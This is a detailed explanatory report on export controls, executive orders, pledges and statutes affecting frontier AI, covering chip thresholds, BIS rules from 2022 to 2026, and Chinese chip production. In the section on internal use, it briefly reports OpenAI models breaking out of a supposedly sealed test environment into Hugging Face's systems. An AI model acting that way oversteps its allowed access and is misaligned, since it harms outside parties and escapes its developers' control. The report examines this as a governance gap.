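# How much export controls, executive orders and summit commitments constrain frontier AI development

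## What does it mean to constrain frontier AI development?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. A handful of companies, most of them American, build such models, and several Chinese firms are some distance behind. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led Epoch AI's index of model capabilities in November 2026, according to *Our latest work*, the nonprofit research group's publication list.

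Governments began seriously restricting frontier AI development in October 2022, when the United States cut off sales to China of the chips most useful for AI. Since then, the US and some of its allies have tightened controls on chipmaking machines, and two US presidents have issued executive orders on AI. Countries and companies have signed pledges at a series of summits. The European Union, California and New York have passed statutes, and in June 2026 the US government used export law against two specific models. Hardly any of these measures are explicitly meant to slow AI development, and even a legally binding one may affect only one stage of a developer's work.

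### What a frontier developer needs

Building a frontier model takes chips, memory, electricity, money, staff and data. Companies most often complain of a shortage of chips. AI chips are processors that do huge amounts of arithmetic in parallel. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives the launch price of Nvidia's H100, a well-known AI chip, as $34,000. A frontier project uses tens or hundreds of thousands of such chips. Each needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is very fast, stacked memory that sits beside the processor. Memory is the most expensive component, and Epoch AI estimates that its share of component spending on the main American AI chips rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025.

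A single chip at full load draws about as much power as a microwave oven, so electricity soon becomes another limit. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's computers drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes.

All this costs more than the companies earn. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, against revenue of $4.5 billion. About $4.1 billion went to computing for research and training, $2.7 billion to computing to serve customers, and $2.9 billion to staff and everything else. These figures are based on press reports of the company's accounts, and Epoch AI calls them somewhat speculative. Spending has since risen sharply, with Anthropic spending nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

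The usual measure of a model's size is its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Companies rarely publish such figures, so larger runs may well exist. The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that real training achieves 15 to 35% of the peak. At 30%, one chip would need about 53,000 years for a run of Grok 4's size, and 100,000 chips would need a little over six months.

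### Training, internal use and release

During training, the developer feeds data through the model and adjusts its weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. The training run that produces a named model is only the last step of a longer effort. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, including roughly $500 million on the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, generating synthetic training data, and unreleased models. At the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs accounted for 22.6% and 12.3% of research and development compute spending.

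A rule that applies to single training runs above some size covers only a small part of what a laboratory does with its chips. Followers may also be able to skip many of the failed experiments, because they can learn from the leader which ideas work. If so, final training runs should take up a larger share of their budgets than of the leader's. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

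Internal use begins when a company's own staff start using a working model. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) describes it as making a model available within the provider instead of releasing it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced systems will first be used inside the companies that develop them. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that companies often run such models with fewer safeguards and give them access to company code and servers. A model at this stage can help build its successor, and Kwon and Casper quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on Claude's "very active role in designing the next Claude".

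A model can also do damage before anyone outside its developer has bought access to it. In July 2026, several of OpenAI's most capable models, running with reduced safeguards in a test environment the company believed was sealed, broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) treat the episode as a failure of containment and say that regulators pay more attention to the terms of public release than to how companies deploy their models.

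A company can release a model to the public by selling access to it or by publishing its weights. If it sells access, the model stays on computers the company controls, so the company can withdraw it later. Once the weights are published, nobody can recall the copies. Running a model for millions of people also takes chips, however it is released. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 for research and training and half for serving users. A chip shortage therefore hurts a developer at every stage, while a ban on release affects only the release stage.

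### Why chips are easier to control than data or ideas

Governments focus on controlling chips because the other inputs to AI, such as data and algorithms, spread more easily. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the fullest early statement of this case, lists four properties that make computing hardware useful to regulators. It is detectable, because a large cluster fills a building the size of several football fields and uses as much electricity as a town. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can disconnect other users, and two people cannot use the same capacity at once. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, and its supply is concentrated in a few firms.

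TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest features on a chip. A government with influence over a few of these suppliers can therefore affect every buyer.

Data, algorithms and weights have none of these properties. Anyone who has downloaded a research paper can copy it at almost no cost, whatever happens to the original. According to the 2024 paper, the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Talent is hard to control for different reasons: skill is difficult to measure, and free societies rightly limit officials' power to tell researchers where to work and what to think about.

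Regulating hardware also leaves gaps. A satellite photograph of a data centre does not show which model is running inside, and developers may learn to spread training over many smaller sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) observes that export controls assume an ability to check who ends up with a chip after its sale, or who rents time on it from abroad, but do not provide that ability. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) argues that chip controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained.

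### The instruments and their stated aims

The table lists the main instruments. An export control usually requires the seller to get a government licence for each export. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Stage it acts on | Enforceable? | Is slowing AI a stated aim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
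| Chip controls | Exporters and resellers; since November 2026 also foreign data centres with certain Chinese customers | Supply of computing power, hence both training and running models | Yes, by licences and penalties, though tracking chips after sale is hard | No. The aim is to deny computing power to particular countries, chiefly China, on security grounds |
| Equipment controls | Makers of chipmaking tools in the US and allied countries | Production of chips, well before any training | Yes, where allied governments also enforce them | No. The aim is again security against a rival |
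| Controls on models | The developer or holder of the weights | Access to a finished model | Yes | No. The aim is to keep capable models from hostile users |
| Executive orders | Federal agencies; developers only where an agency has legal power over them | Varies with the order | Yes within government, until a president revokes the order | No. Aims range from safety reporting to faster development |
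| Summit pledges by states | Governments that sign, politically | None directly | No | No. The aim is cooperation on safety |
| Pledges by companies | Companies that sign | Testing, development and release | Not by themselves | No, though some include a promise to halt under set conditions |
| Statutes | Developers above a threshold of computing power, revenue or both | Mainly release, with partial cover of internal use | Yes, by fines | No. The aims are safety and transparency |

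The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made around the Seoul summit of May 2024, come closest to being an exception. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that they would set themselves. They also judge for themselves when this condition applies.

The official purpose of the chip controls differs a little from how they are commonly described. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* gives the purpose of the 2022 and 2023 rules as countering Chinese military modernisation. The November 2026 rule, as quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), targets "certain foreign actors" who would use American computing technology against US security. Scholars tend to be blunter. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues,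 2026) describes the controls as an attempt to slow China's progress while the United States speeds up its own. Under either description, faster progress at an American laboratory does not show that the policy has failed.

Some controls also aim to widen access. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), the January 2025 rule on chips and model weights was meant both to keep advanced models from malicious actors and to assure trusted foreign buyers of a supply. BIS never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

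Some "enforceable" rules are also harder to enforce than others, because a regulator can fine a company only for breaches it learns of. Ansari notes that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' own figures for training compute, with no independent technical means of checking them. Internal use is even harder to observe because it involves no customers, reviews or price lists. Kwon and Casper found that the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 federal bill, applied enforcement only to external release, although the dangers it named, such as loss of control, can arise inside the company before release.

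### Four effects that are easy to confuse

A measure may slow progress at the leading laboratories, so that a given level of capability is first reached later. It may lengthen a rival's capability lag, the time one group of developers takes to match a level another has already reached. It may delay a release, keeping a finished model from customers for weeks or months. Or it may add cost and paperwork without changing what anyone builds or when.

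A policy can have one of these effects without another. If the US stops chip sales to China, American developers may find more chips for sale at home and move faster. China would then fall further behind, even though the world's most capable model arrived sooner. People concerned about the risks of very powerful AI would judge that outcome differently from people concerned about American primacy.

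A delayed release is an equally poor guide to progress. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. But the order applied to finished models and did not limit the computing power Anthropic could use to develop the next one. A short block on sales harms customers more than research, though a long enough one would eventually constrain development too, because the company's expenses far exceeded its revenue in 2025.

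Release delays can also distort measurements of China's lag. If an American company uses a model internally for four months before selling it, while a Chinese company publishes its weights as soon as training ends, comparing release dates makes the Chinese company look four months closer than it is. By that measure, a rule that delays American releases will seem to have helped China catch up.

The burden of a rule often falls on someone other than an AI developer. When the US began to require licences for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, Nvidia took a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock, as Jin and colleagues recount. The November 2026 rule requires exporters to obtain records of how foreign data centres check their customers, including who owns those customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).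 This paperwork burdens the seller, but the amount of it doesn't show whether it also denies computing power to a Chinese laboratory.

### The counterfactual problem

Measuring any of these effects means comparing what happened with the counterfactual, what would have happened without the policy. Nobody gets to observe that.

An unchanged lead in AI doesn't show whether an export ban worked, because the lead might have shrunk or grown without the ban. Suppose there are two countries, Arden and Brill, and Arden's best models are nine months ahead when it bans chip sales to Brill. Two years later, the lead is still nine months. Without the ban, Brill's developers might have cut the gap to three months, in which case the ban set them back six months. Or, without a chip shortage forcing them to find more efficient methods, they might have fallen fifteen months behind, in which case the ban helped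 them.

In disputes about the real controls, too, both sides can cite the same evidence. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings essay which held that the chip controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress by forcing engineers to make better use of limited computing power. It then points to work by Janet Egan, Paul Scharre and Vivek Chilukuri for the opposing view. Critics of the controls can treat an efficient Chinese model as proof that they backfired, while supporters can argue that the same model would have been better still with more chips.

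Researchers can sometimes use a comparison group to estimate what would have happened without a policy. Jin and colleagues compared Chinese and American programmers around major US policy events by counting "forks", the copies programmers make of a software project to work on it. Weekly forks per repository rose by 0.143 for language-model projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the US. They claim only an association between the controls and a shift towards open models, which seems right. The comparison isolates the effect of the controls only if nothing else affected Chinese programmers differently at the same time, and the launch of a popular Chinese model could easily have done so. Forks also measure interest in open software rather than the capability of a country's best model.

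The same doubt applies to China's drive to make its own chips, which critics often count as a drawback of the controls. Some of that drive is surely a response to them. But *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* notes other observers' point that China was working towards independence in chips long before October 2022, so part of it would have happened anyway.

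## What do the US chip export controls forbid?

The US controls on AI chips require a seller to get a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) before shipping chips above a set performance level to particular countries or companies, rather than banning sales outright. BIS refuses almost all applications under a presumption of denial, but may approve them under case-by-case review. A change of review policy can therefore reopen a market without changing the list of controlled chips, as happened in January 2026.

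The strictest controls apply to Macau and to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists the group's members, including Afghanistan, Cuba, Iran and North Korea, but China is the one that matters for AI. The controls also cover chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, under the foreign direct product rule, which treats certain goods made abroad with US technology as if they were American exports. The controls don't apply to a US laboratory that buys chips for a data centre in Texas, because the chips don't leave the country.

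### October 2022: arithmetic speed and connection speed

The US government began with a letter to Nvidia on 26 August 2022 that, according to the company's disclosure, immediately required a licence to export its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China. The first general control followed on 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). A chip now needed a licence for China if it met two thresholds, one for how fast it exchanged data with other chips and one for how fast it computed. Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022) gives the data threshold as 600 gigabytes a second, counting both directions. A chip met the computing threshold if its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, came to 4,800 or more.

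Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training large models, performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its link to other chips ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so it met both thresholds for control. The newer H100 exceeded both by a wide margin.

Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers the A800 and later the H800, which matched the arithmetic speed of the banned A100 and H100 but had a slower link to other chips, at 400 gigabytes a second. Chinese companies could legally buy these chips for about a year. The slower link matters because a large model is spread over thousands of chips that constantly pass results to each other, but engineers can partly make up for it by arranging the work so that the chips communicate less.

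### October 2023: total processing performance and performance density

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ended those sales with a second rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023. The rule replaced the test of chips' connection speed with two other measures.

The main one is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the operation)

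A multiply-accumulate operation is a multiplication followed by an addition, which is why the formula has a 2 in it. Chipmakers usually count the two steps separately in their advertised speeds, so in practice TPP is the advertised speed times the bit length. The H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It performs twice as many operations at 8 bits, so the 8-bit figure gives nearly the same TPP. When the formats give different results, the highest one counts. TPP is a theoretical peak and does not include the speed of the chip's memory.

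The second measure is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip's logic silicon, in square millimetres

Only silicon with modern, non-planar transistors counts towards the area. The H100's area is 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 19.4. Without this measure, a company could have sold large numbers of small chips, each below the TPP threshold, to be wired together.

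The rule put chips into two classes. The stricter one covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and any with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The A800 and H800 fell into it at once. The second class covers weaker chips that meet either of two combinations:

- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800, with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92
- a TPP of at least 1,600, with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92

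For the second class, BIS created an exception under which an exporter notifies the agency in advance instead of applying for a full licence.

Nvidia then designed the H20, which falls just outside both classes, so Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence. The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, 1.3% below 2,400. Its area is the same 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9, below the threshold of 3.2.

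The table compares Nvidia's main chips, using the company's published specifications.

| Chip | Link to other chips (GB/s) | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Licence needed for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 | about 2,000 | Since August 2022 |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 | about 2,000 | Since October 2023 |
| H100 | 900 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 3,350 | Since August 2022 |
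| H800 | 400 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 3,350 | Since October 2023 |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | Since April 2025 |
| H200 | 900 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 4,800 | Since its launch; case-by-case review since January 2026 |

The H20 has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic power but faster memory. A model has to read its weights from memory to write each word of an answer, so memory speed often limits how fast a chip can run a finished model. The H20 was therefore poor for training but good for serving users. The 2023 thresholds were based only on arithmetic power and silicon area, so they did not limit memory speed.

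The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement from China and Macau to several dozen other countries, though BIS would presume approval for most of them. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country now faced a presumption of denial wherever in the world it took delivery. A Chinese company could therefore no longer avoid the controls by having a subsidiary in Singapore place the order.

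Some of the 43 responses to the 2022 rule complained about its complexity. One commenter told BIS that only a small group of specialists could fully understand it, and that other companies would stop legitimate exports out of caution. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculation. It also defended bringing in the 2022 rule almost immediately, arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile chipmaking equipment and parts for supercomputers. This argument is fair, but Chinese buyers had longer than six months to stock up on A800 and H800 chips.

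### January 2025: country tiers that never applied

In its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to regulate global access to AI chips with a rule that sorted countries into three tiers. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes the rule's worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and for the weights of some closed models.

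The first tier was the United States and 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. Buyers based there could import chips for use there largely without limit. The third tier was Macau and the D:5 countries, which still faced a presumption of denial. All other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Singapore, were in the second tier. Each would have had a default allowance of 790 million TPP through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer a year, or about 1,700 H100s, would not have counted against the allowance, and approved data-centre companies could have exceeded it.

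This was the only chip rule that would have limited American cloud companies' own building plans. To get a general approval for building abroad, such a company would have had to keep at least half its AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any single second-tier country.

According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), most companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule. Two days before then, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce it. The country allowances never restricted a shipment, although they may have affected some companies' plans during the four months when they seemed likely to apply.

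The diffusion rule had moved the 2023 test of a buyer's headquarters from one part of the regulations to another. When BIS stopped enforcing the rule, exporters were unsure for a year whether the test had lapsed too (Holland & Knight, 2026). BIS confirmed at the end of May 2026 that it had not lapsed. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the promise not to enforce covered only controls based on destination, and only in deals that involved no company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, for example, had therefore needed a licence throughout.

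### April to December 2025: reversals over the H20

The Trump administration changed its policy on the H20 twice in 2025 without rewriting the general thresholds. In April it sent Nvidia an is-informed letter, which BIS uses to impose a licence requirement on a single company. The letter covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, connection speed or a combination of the two. BIS in effect added memory bandwidth to its tests, but only for Nvidia. The decision left Nvidia with a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock.

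In July, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences after all. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from such sales in China. Lawyers questioned the arrangement, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. In December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the government. The H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20.

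In about three months, the H20 went from needing no export licence to needing one, and then to a promise that licences would be granted. A Chinese developer planning a data centre that spring could not have known which chips it would be able to buy by autumn.

### January 2026: the H200 and its conditions

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, put the December announcement into law. It moved some chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out.

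BIS named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X is just below the limits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's later B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, is well above them.

The applicant must also meet many other conditions, several of which protect American buyers. It has to certify that the exports will not delay any US customer's order for advanced chips or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for Americans. It may send China and Macau no more than 50% of what it has shipped to US customers for use in the United States. This limit is measured in total TPP for the same product, and the US shipments are counted from its first US sale to the date of the application. If Nvidia had delivered 600,000 H200s to American customers by then, it could export up to 300,000. A chip made only for China,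 as the H20 was, cannot qualify because it has no US sales.

Before each shipment leaves, an independent laboratory must confirm the chips' performance. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the work there and have no financial stake in the deal. It may test a sample from each batch instead of every chip.

Other conditions apply to the buyer, which must describe its physical security and explain how it checks its customers. Military and weapons-related users may not get the chips or rent time on them, nor may companies on the Entity List, the government's main export blacklist. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must give BIS a list of intended customers from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. The exporter must also verify that nobody will pass the weights of models trained on the chips to users not disclosed in the application,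 unless BIS agrees. It is not obvious how BIS would detect a breach, since copying weights leaves no trace at a border.

The new policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies elsewhere, so a Shanghai company may get H200s for a data centre in Shanghai but probably not for one in Johor. This is an odd result if the aim is to monitor how Chinese companies use the chips, though BIS can at least require American testing of the chips that go to Shanghai.

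The 25% payment comes from a tariff, not from the BIS rule. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) describes a parallel rise in US tariffs on chips with the same performance thresholds. President Trump set the rate at 25% in a proclamation of 14 January, using a law that allows tariffs on national-security grounds. The chips come from Taiwan and have to enter the United States for testing before going on to China, so the government can collect the money as an import tariff without formally taxing an export.

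For Nvidia, the conditions amount to a good deal of paperwork. BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year and 28.3 extra hours of work in total, or about 17 minutes per application, but preparing evidence on US sales, factory capacity and each customer's security will surely take longer. Still, the rule loosened the controls, because it made lawful exports of the H200 possible in January 2026.

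### November 2026: renting chips abroad

Until late 2026, the rules mainly targeted whoever took delivery of a chip. A Chinese company that rented computing power from a foreign data centre did not take delivery of any chips. BIS had once advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

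The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted such rentals in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which it released on 16 November and brought into force three days later. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, as a recent executive order requires. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS reviews these applications case by case. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total of 12,000,000 TPP across all the chips.

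About 760 H100s, at 15,800 each, reach the threshold of 12,000,000. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar figure of 750. It takes far fewer of the newest chips to reach the threshold, about 330 for the B200.

This is very little computing power by frontier standards. Dividing 12 million by 16 bits gives 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷. If the chips achieved 40% of that peak, a generous figure for real training, they would perform 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about the size of the largest known one, would then take 1.67 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 53 years.

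A Chinese laboratory can still rent enough computing power to run experiments, train modest models and serve some of its users without its supplier needing a licence under this part of the rule. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, reported that it trained its V3 model of late 2024 in about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. That would take about five months on 760 such chips.

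A Chinese company could also rent capacity just under the threshold at each of several data centres. BIS anticipated this by adding up the capacity of "linked" data centres, which share work over a network as if they were one facility. A training run spread over several sites would need such a link, but sites used separately to answer users' questions or run experiments would not. The threshold therefore limits large training runs more tightly than it limits the total computing power a Chinese company can rent.

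The control can also apply to chips already installed. If a data centre starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold after its chips arrive, its owner or operator must apply for a licence. Centres that were already doing so before the rule came out have until 17 February 2027 (90 days) to get one, or they "face future export restrictions". Shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive under the old rules.

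Much of the rule's force comes from how it defines knowledge. Exporters must now collect records of a data centre's checks on its customers. If the data centre can't or won't hand them over, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use, as Holland & Knight explain. The rule also covers indirect use, so a data centre in Europe may need to worry about a European customer that is training a model for a Chinese client.

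BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which rank products or posts for online shops and social media. According to the definition quoted by Holland & Knight, a system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for that purpose. The operator must also file a report. A Chinese social media company can keep renting chips to choose which videos to show people. In theory, it cannot use the same chips to train a chatbot, but someone would have to inspect the data centre's workload to detect this.

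The second part of the rule restricts chips by destination. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), shipments to about 40 countries already needed a licence, and BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it saw a higher risk of chips being passed on to forbidden buyers there. US-based companies and their subsidiaries are exempt in these five countries if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) adds that the reports are monthly and that other export controls still apply. An American cloud company can therefore keep building in Malaysia without a destination licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one for the same chips.

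US controls treat the United Arab Emirates separately. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* records that controls for the country were eased in July 2026. The November rule requires licences there unless a transaction involves only preapproved parties.

A third part tightens the checks that chip factories make on their customers. A factory must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless it can show otherwise, which makes it harder for a Chinese designer to order them through a front company. BIS has now reduced the ways to overcome this presumption. Holland & Knight warns that the change will immediately affect designers based in Israel that don't already have approval, although the rule mainly targets China.

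BIS formally repealed most of the diffusion rule, including its country tiers. But the November rule brought back something like the second tier for five countries, with no fixed allowance.

The new restrictions may not survive unchanged. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and the lawyers at WilmerHale doubt that it has the legal power to control a service that one foreign company sells to another. They point out that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it this power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, and the lawyers read this unusual authorship as a sign of disagreement within the government.

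BIS also claims that part of the restriction has applied since 2023, when the rules began to require a licence for chips exported "for an entity" with a Chinese parent. BIS now argues that this phrase always covered cases where a Chinese company bought the chips through someone else, or rented more than half of a data centre's computing power. Morrison Foerster call such claims about past deals significant but contestable. If BIS is right, some data centres built for Chinese customers over the past three years were already illegal when they were built. BIS has advised the companies involved to report themselves.

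## Do equipment and memory controls limit Chinese chip production?

China can also make its own AI chips. US, Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking equipment, and a US control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), are meant to make that harder. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei is currently shorter of memory than of processors, although much of the policy debate is about the machines used to print processors.

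### How an AI chip is made, and which steps the controls cover

An AI chip starts as a disc of silicon called a wafer. A lithography machine prints a circuit pattern on it with light, etching tools cut the pattern into the surface, and deposition tools add thin films. The factory repeats this cycle many times and then cuts the wafer into rectangular dies. Separately, a memory maker stacks dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and runs copper connections down through the stack to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A packaging plant then mounts the processor dies and the HBM side by side on a base with very dense wiring.

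The US could not cut China off from chipmaking tools on its own. American firms account for 41% of the value added in chipmaking equipment, and Europe and Japan for 24% each, according to the American Action Forum, a US think tank. The US campaign to restrict China's access began with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) dates American pressure on the Dutch government to 2018. Without that pressure, SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would have received its first EUV machine from ASML in 2019.

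In October 2022, the US added its own controls on tools for advanced chips, and Japan and the Netherlands soon adopted similar ones. The American threshold for processors was the 14/16-nanometre generation. (These names no longer refer to a physical size, but a smaller number means denser circuits.) Within a year, SMIC made a 7-nanometre processor for a Huawei phone. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that SMIC used older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and split each dense pattern into several simpler exposures, as TSMC had done for its early 7-nanometre chips.

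The Dutch restricted exports of the best DUV machines in 2023, but ASML can still export an older model, the NXT:1980i, to China. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, an October 2026 podcast, the researcher Nick Brown says this model is good enough to make the processors in Huawei's AI chips. Brown, who argues for a ban on such sales, estimates that China imported about 90 immersion DUV machines a year in 2024 and 2025, nearly two-thirds of ASML's exports of these machines.

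In December 2024, the US extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold separately, including HBM that South Korean companies make with American equipment. HBM already mounted on a chip falls under the chip rules instead. McGuire points out in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Nvidia's H200 therefore carries a type of HBM that nobody may sell separately to China.

| Step | Main suppliers | Position in early December 2026 |
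|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | The Dutch have blocked sales to China since 2019 |
| Immersion DUV lithography | ASML | The Dutch restrict the best models; most Chinese factories can still buy older ones |
| Etching and deposition | US and Japanese firms | US controls on advanced tools since 2022, with similar but not identical Japanese ones |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | US controls since December 2024 |
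| Packaging | European, Japanese and US firms | Most bonding, cutting and inspection tools are uncontrolled |

### How many AI chips China makes

Published estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ by a factor of four. The US Commerce Department gave the lowest figure, 200,000 chips for all of China. The Decoder reported that SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, projected 805,000 for Huawei alone. McGuire attributes a much lower estimate to the same firm, 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, based on an expected shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* repeats Bloomberg's figures, which came from people familiar with Huawei's plans.

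| Estimate | Method | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | Official statement | 200,000 | – |
| Bloomberg, in IEEE ComSoc | Unnamed sources on Huawei's plans | about 300,000 of the 910C | 600,000 of the 910C; up to 1.6 million dies for all models |
| McGuire, median case | High end of public estimates, with assumed growth | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high case | Double the median case | 800,000 | 2 million |
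| Epoch AI | For 2026, a count of the memory Huawei can obtain | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

Epoch AI's figure for 2026 is the most detailed. It consists of 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, which appear to use slower memory instead of HBM; 430,000 older 910Cs, which use HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in earlier; and 320,000 Ascend 950DTs. About 240,000 of the 950DTs use Chinese HBM, and about 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative.

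These totals overstate Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's because Huawei's chips are slower. Epoch AI therefore converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak arithmetic speed by that of Nvidia's H100. An Ascend 950 is about half as fast as an H100, so the 1.07 million Ascend 950s equal roughly 540,000 H100s. Adding the 910Cs brings Huawei's total to 880,000. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips equal 23 million H100s, about 26 times as many. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei makes 80% of China's AI computing power, which would put the whole country at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 5% of Nvidia's output.

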